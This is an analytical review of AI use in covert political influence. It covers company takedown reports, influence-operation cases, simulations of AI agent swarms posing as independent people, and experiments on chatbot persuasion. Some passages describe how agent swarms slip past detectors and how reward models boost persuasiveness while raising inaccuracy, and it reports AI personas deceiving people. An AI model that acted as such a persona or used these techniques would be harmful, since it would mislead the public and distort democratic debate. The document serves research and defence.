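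A higher category does not always mean a larger audience. One politician's reaction to an obscure article could put an operation in Category Five, while a campaign with hundreds of thousands of views on a single platform might stay in Category Two. The categories have no fixed distance between them, so it makes little sense to average them or use them to say that one operation had twice the reach of another.

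The boundaries between categories also require judgement. Anthropic rated as Category Four an operation built around Radio Lengo Songo, an FM station in the Central African Republic. The Wagner Group, a Russian mercenary organisation, had created and funded the station in 2017, so the operators were largely using their own outlet. But local news organisations also carried the material, which helps to justify the rating.

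But Anthropic rated a campaign linked to an exiled Iranian opposition group only Category Two, although the group had television, satellite and shortwave radio. Anthropic reasoned that the content had stayed within the group's own media. Treating owned stations the same way in both cases might well bring the two ratings closer.

The companies also choose which cases to publish and grade those cases themselves. CyberScoop notes that Nimmo is now OpenAI's principal investigator. His role probably makes OpenAI's use of the scale more faithful to its original meaning, but it does not make the ratings independent.

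### What spread, and why

OpenAI's first five cases, in May 2024, all rated Two or lower, according to Dark Reading's *OpenAI Disrupts 5 AI-Powered, State-Backed Influence Ops* (2024). More than two years later, the French agency's network of nearly 9,000 articles also rated Two, and most of those articles got little visible response from real readers. OpenAI found no evidence that the Chinese campaigns on data centres and tariffs had spread meaningfully beyond their own activity.

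The French agency may not have been targeting only readers, since it designed the articles to raise its sites' search rankings. Likes and shares would not show whether the rankings improved or whether a chatbot had repeated a planted claim. The Council on Foreign Relations' *AI Chatbots Could Lend Influence Campaigns New Credibility* discusses the danger of chatbots repeating such claims.

OpenAI reported in February 2026 that some AI-written posts drew tens of thousands of views, while others it traced to the same batch drew almost none. It concluded that AI-generated content on its own did not appear to be the decisive factor. The popularity of the accounts that posted it seemed to matter much more.

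I find this convincing within limits, because posts from the same batch had much the same origin and still fared very differently. A model wrote all of the posts, so this cannot show whether AI-written posts do better or worse than human ones. Nobody assigned the posts to accounts at random either, and operators might give their best material to their most popular accounts.

The Iranian operation allows a similar comparison, because its operators generated batches of social media comments as well as articles. Bot Mutiny reports that OpenAI rated the articles Category Four and the comments Category Two. The same operators used the same model for both, but the articles appeared in publications that already had readers. One publication had nearly two million followers on Facebook, though Antoniuk does not report how many of them saw an article.

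Here the model may have helped the operators reach more people as well as produce more text. Darren Linvill, who co-directs Clemson University's Media Forensics Hub, told NPR that AI gave the operators language authentic enough for legitimate outlets to publish, which he thought an Iranian operation would have struggled more to produce a few years ago (*OpenAI caught Russians and Iranians using ChatGPT for influence campaigns*, 2026). This fits with OpenAI's finding about popular accounts. Anyone can post badly written text on X, where the difficulty is getting people to see it. An editor may reject a submission for its English, so fluent writing can get operators into outlets that were previously closed to them.

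At least one outlet did less checking than this suggests. One of the fake writers posted in the community section of Daily Kos, an American political site whose staff do not review community posts before publication.

Across its 30 cases, OpenAI found that operations that placed material in real media tended to spread further than those that depended on fake accounts. This is partly true by definition, because getting into the press moves an operation up the Breakout Scale. Still, the pattern is plausible and not confined to Iran. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (2025) describes a Chinese operation that placed long anti-American articles in mainstream Latin American news outlets.

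The operation with OpenAI's highest rating, which OpenAI called Dark Clark, used AI mostly for office work. Its operators, apparently in Russia, wanted to damage Ukraine's reputation in Latin America. They said that in May 2026 they posed as education officials in Lima and told schools to hold events about Ukraine featuring Stepan Bandera, who led a Ukrainian nationalist movement that sided with the Nazis and killed Poles and Jews.

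A Peruvian outlet reported that one school had held such an event. According to NPR, a Polish report on it then prompted a far-right member of the European Parliament to suggest banning entry to people who professed support for Bandera. That response raised the operation to Category Five, making it the first at that level that OpenAI had disrupted.

The essential tool in this hoax was an email from a false address. The operators used ChatGPT mostly to report to their superiors, but also for some fake leaked documents and audio scripts. At least some of their false claims spread widely enough to draw fact-checks and official denials. They also ran a research centre whose local employees did real work and apparently did not know who was paying them. Lautman (2026), in *OpenAI Disrupts Another Russian Influence Operation With Possible Links to Prigozhin’s Network*, adds that OpenAI found more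 than 60 articles from the centre, many of them original research.

The operators' experience may explain more of this than AI does. Anthropic tied the Central African radio operation to Politology, a network that grew out of the influence work of Yevgeny Prigozhin, Wagner's late leader. OpenAI found possible links between Dark Clark and the same network, though it could not establish that one organisation was behind both operations. If one was, two of the most successful operations in the companies' reports were run by people who had years of experience in influence work before they had chatbots.

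At the radio station, too, Claude did a good deal of management work. The operator supplied the topics and a pro-Russian line, and the model turned them into scripts and posts for daily broadcast. It also drafted employment contracts that required loyalty to the country's president and to Russia, and helped score the staff. When Claude pointed out the political weighting in the scores, the operator gave the weighting a neutral name and carried on. The operator also wanted to name real people as militants so that the security forces would act against them. Claude refused to help, and the operator switched to claims from anonymous sources.

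Anthropic found the widest genuine reach where state media distributed the material, though the figures for individual items can be modest even there. One Telegram post that matched Claude's text had about 2,000 views, while other text was broadcast on air. Anthropic does not know what share of these outlets' work passed through Claude, so the outlets' total audience doesn't measure the model's contribution.

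### Reach and belief

Researchers outside the AI companies have measured reach more directly. Linvill and Patrick Warren, also of Clemson, studied Storm-1516, a Russian campaign that plants invented stories and uses influencers to spread them. They explained in an interview, *Researchers Say Propaganda Doesn't Have to Persuade to Work* (Jackson and Hendrix, 2026), how they tracked 11 stories about the supposed extravagance of Ukraine's president, Volodymyr Zelenskyy.

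The method relies on words that were rare in posts about Zelenskyy until a false story introduced them. For example, hardly anyone on X mentioned Cartier and Zelenskyy together before the campaign claimed that his wife had bought a million dollars' worth of Cartier jewellery. The researchers measured the share of posts about him that contained each story's distinctive word, before and after the story appeared. On average, about 8% of X posts about Zelenskyy in the week after a story appeared were about that story.

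That is a lot of attention, and the baseline makes it unlikely that people would have been talking about Cartier anyway. But the count includes anyone who repeated a story to mock or debunk it. Linvill argues that this need not matter to the Russians, who want to change what people talk about more than what they think. A politician who sees a rumour everywhere may assume that voters believe it. A campaign could plausibly work this way without persuading many people, but a count of posts is not evidence that any politician reacted like this.

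The study also does not isolate the effect of AI, because it measures how far the stories travelled, and influencers were central to spreading them. Wack and colleagues measured what changed when a propaganda site adopted a model, but not how many more people the site reached as a result. Even together, the two findings do not quite show how much AI increases reach, because a site can double its output without finding anyone to share it.

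Renée DiResta, who worked on the 2023 forecast with Goldstein, makes a similar distinction in *Production, Persuasion, and Power* (2026). She concludes that generative AI can increase both the quantity and the quality of foreign influence campaigns, but that whether these campaigns influence public opinion remains an open question. The evidence supports both points, because it is good evidence that operators find models useful but contains very little about the campaigns' audiences.

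### What the companies cannot see

In GZERO Media's *Generative influence*, Josh Goldstein warned people not to "over-index" on the early cases OpenAI published, which had little impact. The warning still applies because a company can only describe the operators it catches, and careless ones are probably easier to catch. Linvill thinks the Dark Clark staff had ChatGPT write their reports to save themselves work, and that this helped expose them.

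Companies also miss some operations on their own services. Anthropic first learned of the radio operation from a tip by INPACT/All Eyes on Wagner, an investigative project. According to Lautman, INPACT had found invoices for ChatGPT and Claude subscriptions linked to a coordinator in the Central African Republic. Without the tip, the operation might have continued for some time.

Low ratings are hard to interpret for a different reason: a campaign may have been stopped before it had time to spread. Anthropic says it stopped the French network before it could build a real audience. If so, the network's Category Two rating partly reflects the ban. We can't tell whether another year would have brought the network more readers or just another 9,000 unread articles.

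Once material is public, the AI companies have to rely on visible engagement, press reports and the operators' own accounts, none of which is very reliable. Fake accounts can inflate engagement, and private groups are hard to observe. Operators may also exaggerate to impress their superiors or customers. The Dark Clark staff claimed credit for events they had nothing to do with, and Anthropic could not verify the millions of views recorded by the firm behind a platform for manipulating Malaysian elections.

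The companies' commercial and political interests also affect the evidence. OpenAI, which has an interest in new data centres, published a report on foreign attempts to stir up opposition to them. CyberScoop points out that OpenAI is not neutral on the subject, but that it did not blame foreign propaganda for Americans' opposition. The report's engagement figures support that restraint.

American companies' reports may also give a lopsided view of who uses, or considers using, AI for covert influence. Most of the state-linked operations above come from Russia, China and Iran, but Biddle (2025), in *Pentagon Document*, reported that the United States was interested in acquiring technology for AI-generated propaganda campaigns overseas.

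The largest gap may be private copies of open-weight models (those with downloadable weights), which nobody monitors. Musser's cost estimates suggest that monitoring by AI companies does little to raise a propagandist's costs when such a model is available. Operators also divide work between services. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2025) describes an operation, probably Russian, that used ChatGPT to write prompts for what appeared to be other companies' video generators, so each company would have seen only part of the work.

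The Chinese status reports are rare evidence of this hidden activity. They describe the use of locally run models, especially Chinese ones, which OpenAI could not have monitored. OpenAI learned of this use because someone involved asked ChatGPT to edit the reports.

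## Groups of AI agents posing as independent people

In most of the operations that OpenAI and Anthropic have exposed, a model wrote the posts, and people or simple scripts published them. An AI agent can do the publishing too. An agent is a program that gives a language model information about its surroundings, such as activity on a social network. It has the model choose a next step, such as answering a comment or following someone, and carries it out. One operator can give hundreds of agents their own accounts and a shared aim, and together they can look like a crowd of independent people.

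Older bots did much less. If the consultant from the mayoral election ran fifty fake residents as ordinary bots, they would all post the link to the land story on a schedule, and none would answer a neighbour who asked which piece of land it was. Agents could answer. Each would have a stored biography and a record of its past conversations, so one posing as a retired bus driver who complained about his knee in January would still claim to have a bad knee in March. If complaints about parking drew more replies than the land story, the agents could switch to parking. Two of them might quarrel in public over the school budget while both opposing the mayor.

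*How malicious AI swarms can threaten democracy* (Schroeder, Cha and colleagues, 2025) calls a group of AI agents posing as independent people a malicious AI swarm. By its definition, the agents have persistent identities and memories, and pursue shared goals while varying their tone and content. The agents also adapt in real time to how people respond, need little human oversight and can work across platforms.

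According to the paper, which *Science* published in 2026, this would let one operator direct thousands of personas that act on their own and synchronise only occasionally. The agents could map a social network, find receptive communities and join them. Realistic avatars, local slang and irregular posting times would get them past detectors that look for copies. They could also test huge numbers of small variations on a message and keep the best ones. Because agents don't get tired or bored, they could stay in a community for years.

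### Why a fake crowd might persuade

The central worry is false consensus. People judge what others think partly from what they see others say, and they tend to move towards what looks like the common view. Suppose 30 residents comment on a plan for a bus lane, 18 for it and 12 against. If ten agents posing as residents add comments against it, the thread has 22 against and 18 for. None of the agents has to say anything false about the plan, but a councillor who reads the thread may conclude that the town dislikes it.

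Agreement is also evidence if people reach their views separately. Suppose each resident has a 60% chance of being right about whether a junction is dangerous, and the odds start out even. If ten residents independently agree, the odds that they are right are *(0.6 / 0.4)¹⁰*, or about 58 to 1. If one person wrote all ten comments, the odds are only 3 to 2. A reader who mistakes those comments for ten independent views will be far too confident. Schroeder and colleagues likewise point out that the "wisdom of crowds" depends on independent judgements.

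Some experiments with real people support this, at least for factual questions. Lee and Lee (2026), in *Multi-Agent Consensus as a Cognitive Bias Trigger in Human-AI Interaction*, had 127 people discuss a factual claim and a question of values in a group chat with three AI agents. On factual claims, people's opinions moved furthest and fastest when all three agents opposed them. On questions of values, opinions moved less, and less consistently.

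Three opponents can also offer more arguments than one, so the effect may not come from their number alone. When the agents sounded repetitive or scripted, participants often suspected coordinated pressure and became surer of their original view, so a clumsy swarm could backfire. Lee and Lee measured opinions only during a session of about half an hour and did not test the effect of years of slow pressure in an online community.

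Promoting an opinion may have the most effect when people are already closely divided. In *An experimental study of the influence of anonymous information on social media* (2025), researchers promoted opinions of unknown origin to participants. When they promoted the second most popular opinion, it swapped places with the most popular one in 70% of cases.

Simple signs of approval seem to have less effect. In *A field experiment of social influence and behavioral contagion with bots*, Oda, Makovi and colleagues (2026) studied 2,442 Reddit users, most of whom received a small symbolic award from either an apparently human account or an obvious bot. The awards did not make people more active. Recipients of a bot's award seemed to post slightly less if the message described it as a lottery prize. The experiment measured activity, not opinions, and Oda and colleagues warn that the result may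 not hold for bots that simulate conversation, as those in a swarm would.

### What the swarm paper forecasts and what it documents

Schroeder and colleagues expect false consensus to lead to other harms. Agents could give each community its own version of events, leaving communities with less in common. They could harass a journalist from thousands of seemingly unconnected accounts until she withdraws from public life, or spread doubts about an electoral commission until people accept a postponed election. If readers suspect that machines write much of what they see, they may retreat into private groups or listen mainly to celebrities. Schroeder and colleagues acknowledge that some of this retreat could be healthy, for instance if people rely more on accountable news outlets.

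It calls these pathways "conditional claims", and they depend heavily on how platforms rank and moderate posts. The developments it documents are more modest, and none of them requires a swarm. Models can write persuasive text, deepfakes appeared in several election campaigns in 2024, and a pro-Kremlin network has filled websites with articles apparently meant for the programs that gather text for AI models.

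The paper's main historical comparison also gives some reason for doubt. During the Internet Research Agency's 2016 campaign on Twitter, 1% of users saw 70% of its content, and researchers detected no effect on opinions or turnout. Schroeder and colleagues take this as an example of the limits of human operators, who are expensive and slow to experiment. But such a concentrated audience suggests that the agency also struggled to find new readers. Writing more posts would not solve that, because AI agents would still have to get into communities that the Russian staff could not.

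Schroeder, Lutscher and colleagues (2026) reported in *Automated Disinformation and Malicious AI Swarms*, a follow-up about Africa, that by October 2026 there was still "no clear evidence" of fully autonomous swarms running influence operations at scale. They expect mixed operations to come first, with people providing local knowledge and trusted accounts while models produce content in volume and translate it. They also set out four levels of capability, which help to classify the known cases.

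| Level | What happens | Closest known case |
|---|---|---|
| AI-assisted content | People use a model to write, translate or vary messages | The Kenyan tweets |
| Coordinated personas | Many accounts with different identities push one line, largely under human direction | The Malaysian platform, described below |
| Adaptive campaign | Agents change messages or targets in response to engagement, with less supervision | Simulations |
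| Goal-revising swarm | Agents also change their intermediate aims and redistribute tasks | None |

### Swarms in simulation

Researchers have tried to study the higher levels by building artificial social networks in which a language model plays every user, honest or not.

Orlando, Saeedi and colleagues (2025), in *Emergent Coordinated Behaviors in Networked LLM Agents*, placed ten covert operators among 40 ordinary users. They told the operators to promote a political candidate and a hashtag, but didn't tell them how to coordinate. In one version, the operators knew only the goal. In another, they also knew who their teammates were, and in a third, they met every five rounds to review their results and agree on a strategy.

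The operators' coordination increased nearly as much when they knew who their teammates were as when they held meetings. Re-shares of one another's posts rose from 82% to 96% of all their re-shares when they knew their teammates, and made up 94% with meetings. Ordinary users re-shared each operator post an average of 0.75 times in the first version, 1.02 times in the second and 1.19 times in the third. However, the operators' audience did not become more diverse, and users who already leaned towards the candidate took up the hashtag much faster than opponents did.

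In *When Autonomy Goes Rogue*, Ren, Xie and colleagues (2025) simulated 900 ordinary users and 100 malicious agents, and found that groups without a leader spread more misinformation than groups that took orders from one. The researchers think this was because the leaderless agents tried a wider range of tactics. With the total amount of malicious activity held constant, a single agent reduced the spread of misinformation, while more than ten increased it substantially. Adding more agents eventually brought smaller increases.

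The largest of these simulations, *IO Factory* (Olejnik, Dong and colleagues, 2026), also tracked opinions. It had 10,000 simulated civilians, 1,000 operators and a hidden manager that sent the operators guidance. Each of 13 runs had a baseline run with the same population but no operators. On a scale from 0 to 10, one campaign raised trust in Russia and support for eating insects by about 0.13 points each compared with the baseline, and another lowered trust in public institutions by 0.34. A further run showed that the software could handle 100,000 civilians.

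It would be a mistake to read those shifts as a forecast. Whenever a civilian encountered a relevant post, a model judged the post and a formula changed the civilian's opinion by

*Δ = p × τ × u × r × λ × d × γ*

Here *p* is the post's judged persuasiveness, *τ* is the civilian's trust in its source, and *u* is how readily that civilian changes their mind. The weight *r* falls with repetition, *λ* sets how fast the opinion can move, *d* is the direction of the post, and *γ* is the judge's confidence. Doubling *λ* would double each shift until opinions reached the end of the scale, so Olejnik and colleagues state that their results do not estimate real-world persuasion.

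All three simulations are better evidence about the operators than about the public. They show that agents can divide up work and support one another without detailed instructions, but the "public" those agents influence is made up of models too. Operators also made up between one in eleven and one in five of the accounts, a share that could occur in a village Facebook group but hardly on a whole platform.

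### GoLaxy

Brett Goldstein (not the Goldstein of the 2023 forecast) and Brett Benson of Vanderbilt University think a Chinese company, GoLaxy, has already used something like a swarm. In a guest essay in The Salt Lake Tribune (2025), they called AI-driven propaganda "operational" and based their claims about GoLaxy on 399 pages of leaked documents, which include descriptions of a "Smart Propaganda System", or GoPro. In The Record's *The GoLaxy papers*, Benson describes lifelike personas that adapt as they engage with people. Goldstein describes them a little more cautiously as "in theory, tailored to the individual".

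The documents are much better evidence of GoLaxy's ambitions than of working agents. The New York Times' *China Turns to A.I. in Information Warfare* (2025) says it is unclear from the documents whether GoLaxy ever used GoPro to generate and distribute propaganda automatically, or how effective its campaigns were. Most of the documents that carry dates are from 2020, 2022 and 2023. GoLaxy denied building a bot network, and former US officials had seen no evidence that the company was running influence operations in the United States.

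Some accounts of the leak have a timeline problem. Axios' *Foreign disinformation enters AI-powered era* reports that GoLaxy created personas with tools including DeepSeek's reasoning model, and allegedly used them before Taiwan's 2024 election. DeepSeek released that model in January 2025, a year after the vote, so any personas used before the election must have been made without it, perhaps with an older model.

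The GoLaxy campaigns that have been described in more detail seem fairly conventional. During the pandemic, GoLaxy used fake Facebook accounts to amplify Elon Musk's praise of China's Covid policy, apparently with little effect. In December 2023, it recommended messages that it or others could use to exploit divisions in Taiwan.

GoLaxy's data collection looks more substantial. The company claimed to have profiles of 117 current and former members of the US Congress. Taipei Times (2026) reported that Doublethink Lab, a Taipei research group that analysed the documents, had found a database of Taiwanese politicians' religion, education and job histories. Such data would be useful for running a swarm, but also for ordinary propaganda or intelligence work.

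### The Malaysian platform and its neighbours

The evidence is firmer for a commercial platform aimed at Malaysia, because Anthropic could see its operators using Claude to write the software. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) links the platform to BBS Bilisim Teknolojileri, an Istanbul technology company that sold access to it. The software combined census data with millions of voter records to target all 222 parliamentary constituencies, especially on race, religion and royalty. The operators also ran a fake news site and fabricated dossiers about an opposition politician.

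The platform managed about a thousand fake accounts on X. Each went through a warm-up period to look real before joining a campaign. The software also regularly changed its IP address, an identifier that helps trace a user's connection. Users could set how many artificial views a target should receive through a dashboard, and one request was for a million views on the prime minister's account.

This is a sophisticated way to fake popularity, but Anthropic does not describe the accounts as holding conversations or working out their own tactics. A thousand accounts spread evenly would be only four or five per constituency. Anthropic rated the operation Category Two on the Breakout Scale because it found no evidence that real communities had picked up the material.

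Another case in the same report comes closer to a conversational agent. Operators linked to an exiled Iranian opposition group had Claude study about 8,400 Telegram posts by a real activist, copy his style and chat with his contacts, who apparently did not know the account was AI-assisted. The agent had long-term memory files, so it could keep producing content without someone directing every session. But a committee still approved material, and the impersonation exploited relationships the activist had built.

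The operators value the appearance of independence. Anthropic linked a network of about 300 fake influencer accounts to officials of the United Arab Emirates. An internal report on the network called its "independence" its "greatest strategic asset".

No one has shown that any of these networks shifted public opinion, although a gradual change would be particularly hard to notice. The claim that swarms can change opinion still rests on experiments and forecasts.

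### What agents would need to win real followers

For an AI agent, sounding human is probably easier than building a following. University of Zurich researchers have already run undisclosed AI accounts in a Reddit debating forum. To build a following, an agent also needs an account that stays up for months, a platform that shows its posts to strangers, and something to offer that people can't get elsewhere. Agents that mainly share one another's posts, as the operators in Orlando and colleagues' study did, can appear active without reaching new people.

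A lack of local knowledge is another obstacle. Models perform worse in many African languages than in English because they have less data to learn from, and mistakes about a proverb or local history may expose a persona as fake. The shortage of data also weakens automated moderation, so Schroeder and colleagues warn in their paper on Africa against treating these languages as a protective barrier. An operator can also hire a local person to correct the text.

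A swarm may not need a large following if it reaches people who influence others. Only 36% of people in the International Telecommunication Union's Africa region used the internet in 2025, compared with 74% worldwide, but those who are online include many journalists, politicians and teachers. If a radio presenter mistakes a fabricated argument on X for national opinion and discusses it on air, the argument can reach listeners who have never seen a social media post, and they won't have the clues that might have exposed it as fake.

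### What coordination gives away

To create false consensus, agents have to promote the same position, which leaves traces. According to *Optimal and heuristic strategies for evaluating the influence of coordinated behavior* (2026), investigators look for similar or duplicated text, suspicious timing and unusual patterns of connection. Orlando and colleagues' operators would have been fairly conspicuous, because their posts scored about 0.9 on a measure of similarity, against roughly 0.62 for ordinary users, and they were around three times as similar in what they re-shared.

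Those operators were not trying to hide. Ren and colleagues tested a detector that examined each agent's behaviour and banned the ones it judged malicious. The remaining malicious agents began to imitate ordinary users, and the detector's average accuracy fell from 94.7% to 91.3%. Even 94.7% may be less impressive than it sounds. One agent in ten was malicious at the start, so if accuracy means the share of agents classified correctly, a detector that flagged no agents would have scored 90%.

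This problem is harder on real platforms. If a network has a million accounts, a thousand of them fake, a detector that catches 95% of the fakes but wrongly flags 5% of genuine users would flag 950 fakes and almost 50,000 real people. Some of those people would be protesters or football fans who post the same things at the same time because they care about the same cause or team.

For this reason, Schroeder and colleagues aim to make swarms more expensive to run and easier to detect, and do not expect to stop them all. In the *Science* paper, they propose constant monitoring with public audits, data access for independent researchers, and labels that let users hide posts from likely swarms. They would also cut off advertising revenue and disrupt the trade in fake engagement, which could hurt a business like the Malaysian platform. They also consider openly labelled defensive agents, but call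 this perhaps the most dangerous option because a government could use them against its critics.

One of their most promising proposals is stronger proof that an account belongs to a person. Its drawbacks are that many people lack identity documents and dissidents may need anonymity, although a platform could verify people and still let them post under a pseudonym. It would also do little about the mixed operations they expect first, in which a real person with a verified account posts text that a model wrote.

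## How far a conversation with a chatbot changes political opinions

In most experiments on AI persuasion, researchers pay people to discuss politics with a chatbot and then measure how far their opinions move. These experiments test the effect of a conversation once someone is having it, but not whether an AI agent on a social network could find people to argue with. The evidence on the effects of these conversations is now fairly good, and the effects are larger than those of ordinary political advertising.

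### The standard experiment

To test whether a chatbot can persuade people to support a lower motorway speed limit, researchers could first ask participants to rate their agreement with the proposal from 0 to 100. They would then randomly assign each person either to a chatbot instructed to argue for the lower limit or to a control group that has no persuasive conversation. Afterwards, everyone would answer the same question again.

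Suppose both groups start at an average of 50. The people who talked to the persuasive chatbot finish at 60 and the control group finishes at 52, so the effect is 60 − 52, or 8 points. The chatbot group would probably have gained the other two points anyway, perhaps because answering a question gets people thinking about it. If the averages a month later are 55 and 52, 3 of the 8 points remain, or 37.5% of the effect.

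Random groups rarely start out exactly equal, so researchers usually adjust for the first answer with a regression:

*after = a + b × T + c × before + e*

Here *T* is 1 for people who talked to the persuasive chatbot and 0 for the control group, and *b* is the effect of the chatbot. The constant *a* and the weight *c* describe how second answers normally depend on first ones, and *e* is the remaining individual variation.

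An 8-point effect is the average change in people's answers, not the percentage of people who changed sides. Everyone might have moved 8 points, or one person in ten might have moved 80. Moving from 46 to 54 crosses the midpoint, but someone who moves from 90 to 82 still strongly agrees. Some researchers report effects in standard deviations, a measure of how widely people's answers are spread. If the standard deviation is 25 points, an 8-point effect is 0.32 standard deviations.

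### What makes a chatbot more persuasive

*The levers of political persuasion with conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, *Science*, December 2025) describes three experiments of this kind with British adults. The experiments involved 42,357 people, some of whom took part more than once, for a reported total of 76,977 participants. They used 19 models and 707 political positions, balanced between left and right. Participants had to complete only two turns of conversation to be paid, but their conversations averaged seven turns and nine minutes.

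Some participants read a 200-word message instead of having a conversation. A message written by OpenAI's GPT-4.5 moved them 6.9 points, and a conversation with the same model moved people 3.6 points further, so the written message had roughly two-thirds of the conversation's effect. *Testing theories of political persuasion using AI* (Argyle, Busby and colleagues, 2025) found that interactive messages were not clearly more persuasive than a generic one, but it was a smaller study and could easily have missed a difference of three or four points.

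The effects faded but did not vanish. A month after people talked to GPT-4o, between 36% and 42% of the initial shift remained.

Hackenburg and colleagues then asked what makes one model more persuasive than another. Larger models were somewhat more persuasive, with the effect rising by about 1.6 points for every tenfold increase in pre-training computation. But in a direct comparison, the March 2025 version of GPT-4o was 3.5 points more persuasive than the August 2024 version, although the two were probably the same size and differed only in their post-training. The later version also beat GPT-4.5 and xAI's Grok-3, which were probably much larger.

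Post-training aimed at persuasion raised the chatbot's effect on opinions by as much as 51%. Reward modelling was the method that worked. The researchers fine-tuned a copy of GPT-4o on 56,283 earlier conversations to predict, from a conversation so far, how much a given reply would change the person's opinion. In new conversations, the chatbot drafted at least 12 replies at every turn, and the participant saw only the one with the highest predicted effect. This method selects more persuasive replies without improving the chatbot that writes them.

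Using a reward model to choose among drafts added 2.3 points to a baseline of 7.3 on open-weight models. Fine-tuning the same models on about 9,000 of the most persuasive earlier conversations made no clear difference. With the reward model, a version of Meta's Llama small enough to run on a laptop became at least as persuasive as the August 2024 GPT-4o. A propagandist could run such a system without any AI company noticing, but would first need tens of thousands of conversations in which participants' opinions were measured to train it. For commercial models, the reward model added only about 0.6 points. Hackenburg and colleagues suggest that those models' drafts are too similar for choosing among them to help much.

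The models' instructions also affected how far they moved people. Each model received one of eight prompts at random. Models instructed to concentrate on facts and evidence moved people the most, by 10.6 points, compared with 8.3 for those given a basic prompt to be as persuasive as possible. This difference is the 27% gain in the paper's headline figures. Storytelling and appeals to what other people think worked less well than facts. Two techniques with a good record among human campaigners did worse than the basic prompt: moral reframing, which ties a position to the listener's own values, and deep canvassing, which begins by drawing out the listener's views at length. Giving the model personal information about the listener added less than half a point.

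### More claims, and more false ones

After the factual prompt succeeded, the researchers counted the checkable claims in each conversation, a measure they call information density. Across the prompts, each additional claim was associated with about 0.3 points more persuasion. Information density accounted for 44% of the explainable variation in persuasion between experimental conditions overall, and 75% among commercial models.

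The estimated correlation between the number of claims and persuasion was 0.77, with an uncertainty interval from 0.09 to 0.99, so the link is probably real but its strength is quite uncertain. The researchers randomised the prompts but not the number of claims, so the correlation does not prove that the claims themselves persuade people. A prompt that asks for evidence may also make a chatbot sound more confident or better organised.

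Hackenburg and colleagues had a model with web search score the accuracy of 466,769 claims from 0 to 100, and counted scores above 50 as accurate. By this rather lenient standard, 81% of the claims were accurate. On a sample of messages, the model's scores agreed well with those of professional fact-checkers. The changes that made chatbots more persuasive often made them less accurate.

| Change | Effect on persuasion | Effect on accuracy |
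|---|---|---|
| Ten times the pre-training computation | +1.6 points | Better, among models with identical post-training |
| Reward model added to open-weight models | +2.3 points | Share of accurate claims fell by 2.2 points |
| Open-weight models fine-tuned on persuasive conversations | No clear change | Share rose by 4.9 points |
| OpenAI's newer post-training of GPT-4o | +3.5 points | Share fell by 12.5 points |
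| Prompt asking for facts and evidence | +2.3 points on average | Share fell from 78% to 62% for the March 2025 GPT-4o |

When the researchers combined the most persuasive settings, they estimated an average effect of 15.9 points, and 26.1 points among people who had initially disagreed. These conversations contained about 22.5 claims each, of which 30% were inaccurate. The study's average conversation contained 5.6 claims, of which 16% were inaccurate. Participants in the most persuasive conversations therefore saw about seven inaccurate claims in a few minutes, compared with about one in an average conversation.

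The evidence that the models persuaded people by lying to them is weak. After the researchers controlled for the total number of claims, conversations with more false claims were no more persuasive. Telling one large model to make up information did not make it more persuasive either, but this was a weak test because the instruction raised the share of inaccurate claims by only 2.5 points. The models probably made false claims because they ran short of accurate facts when pressed for more and more of them.

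### Candidates in three countries

Most people have no settled view on many of those 707 positions, so opinions about presidential candidates ought to be harder to shift. *Persuading voters using human–artificial intelligence dialogues* (Lin, Czarnek and colleagues, 2025) reports experiments around the 2024 US election and the 2025 elections in Canada and Poland. In the United States, 2,306 people exchanged three rounds of messages with a model that argued for Kamala Harris or Donald Trump. Its instructions were to be respectful, stick to facts and tailor its case to what the participant cared about.

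The pro-Harris model moved likely Trump voters 3.9 points towards Harris on a 100-point scale. That is about four times the effect of video advertisements from the previous two presidential elections, according to 404 Media's *Scientists Are Increasingly Worried AI Will Sway Elections*. David Rand, a senior author of the study, told Scientific American that the general shift of a couple of points was "not a huge effect", though clearly larger than that of campaign advertising. About a third of the effect remained a month later, according to *AI chatbots can persuade voters*, a commentary on both studies by Vargiu and Nai (2025).

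A referee pointed out in the published peer-review file, *Persuading Voters using Human-AI Dialogues* (2025), that a Trump supporter who moves from 100 to 96 will still vote for Trump, and asked how many people had switched. Lin and colleagues also asked participants how they would vote if the election were held that day. The share choosing Harris was 3.1 percentage points higher after a conversation with the pro-Harris model than after one with the pro-Trump model. The share choosing Trump was 2.2 points higher after the pro-Trump conversation than after the pro-Harris one. Because these gaps compare conversations that favored opposing candidates, the effect of each conversation on its own was smaller.

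The corresponding gaps were much larger abroad, at 8.4 and 9.8 points for the two main candidates in Canada and 9.5 and 6.3 in Poland. In Massachusetts, where about 500 people discussed a ballot measure on legalising psychedelic drugs, opinion shifted by more than ten points on the 100-point scale. One plausible reason is that nearly every American already knew a great deal about Trump, so the chatbot had less to tell them.

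The American model was also meant to encourage its candidate's supporters to vote and discourage the other candidate's supporters from voting. It raised the stated likelihood of voting by about 2.5 points among its candidate's supporters but had no detectable effect among the other candidate's.

In Canada, Lin and colleagues randomly assigned some participants to a model that had to avoid facts and evidence, which tests the role of facts more directly than counting claims does. When the model argued for the Conservative leader Pierre Poilievre, support for him rose by 7.2 percentage points with the usual model and 2.5 with the restricted one. But the restriction did not significantly reduce the model's effect when it argued for his opponent, Mark Carney, and it made no significant difference to vote choice in Poland.

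Vargiu and Nai report that, in all three countries, chatbots arguing for right-leaning candidates made more inaccurate claims than those arguing for left-leaning ones, although all were instructed to be truthful. A campaign that used such a model could therefore spread falsehoods without meaning to.

### Human persuaders and newer models

None of this shows whether a chatbot persuades better than a person would. *Large Language Models Are More Persuasive Than Incentivized Human Persuaders*, a 2025 paper by Schoenegger, Salvi and colleagues, bases the claim in its title on an experiment in which people and a model tried to steer quiz participants towards right or wrong answers. The human persuaders had a financial reason to succeed.

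Chatbots may be no more persuasive than humans on political questions. Walter (2025), in *Using AI Persuasion to Reduce Political Polarization*, compared a chatbot with incentivised human persuaders and a written text on immigration policy. All three brought the 838 participants closer to moderate positions, with no statistically significant difference between them. This may be because people give up a quiz answer more readily than a political view, but a study of this size could also have missed a modest advantage for the chatbot. *A Meta-Analysis of the Persuasive Power of Large Language Models* (2025) found only seven studies in the wider literature that met its criteria, and their measures ranged from changed attitudes to how effective people thought a message was.

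The models in the British experiments are now old. In *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models*, Chen, Kalla and Le (2026) tested later ones on the minimum wage and on college tuition for illegal immigrants. On tuition, they also showed some participants a video of a human advocate. The video lasted a minute at most and the advocate could not respond to participants, so it is a weak benchmark for human persuasion in general. Anthropic's Claude Sonnet models tended to be more persuasive than models from OpenAI, Google and xAI.

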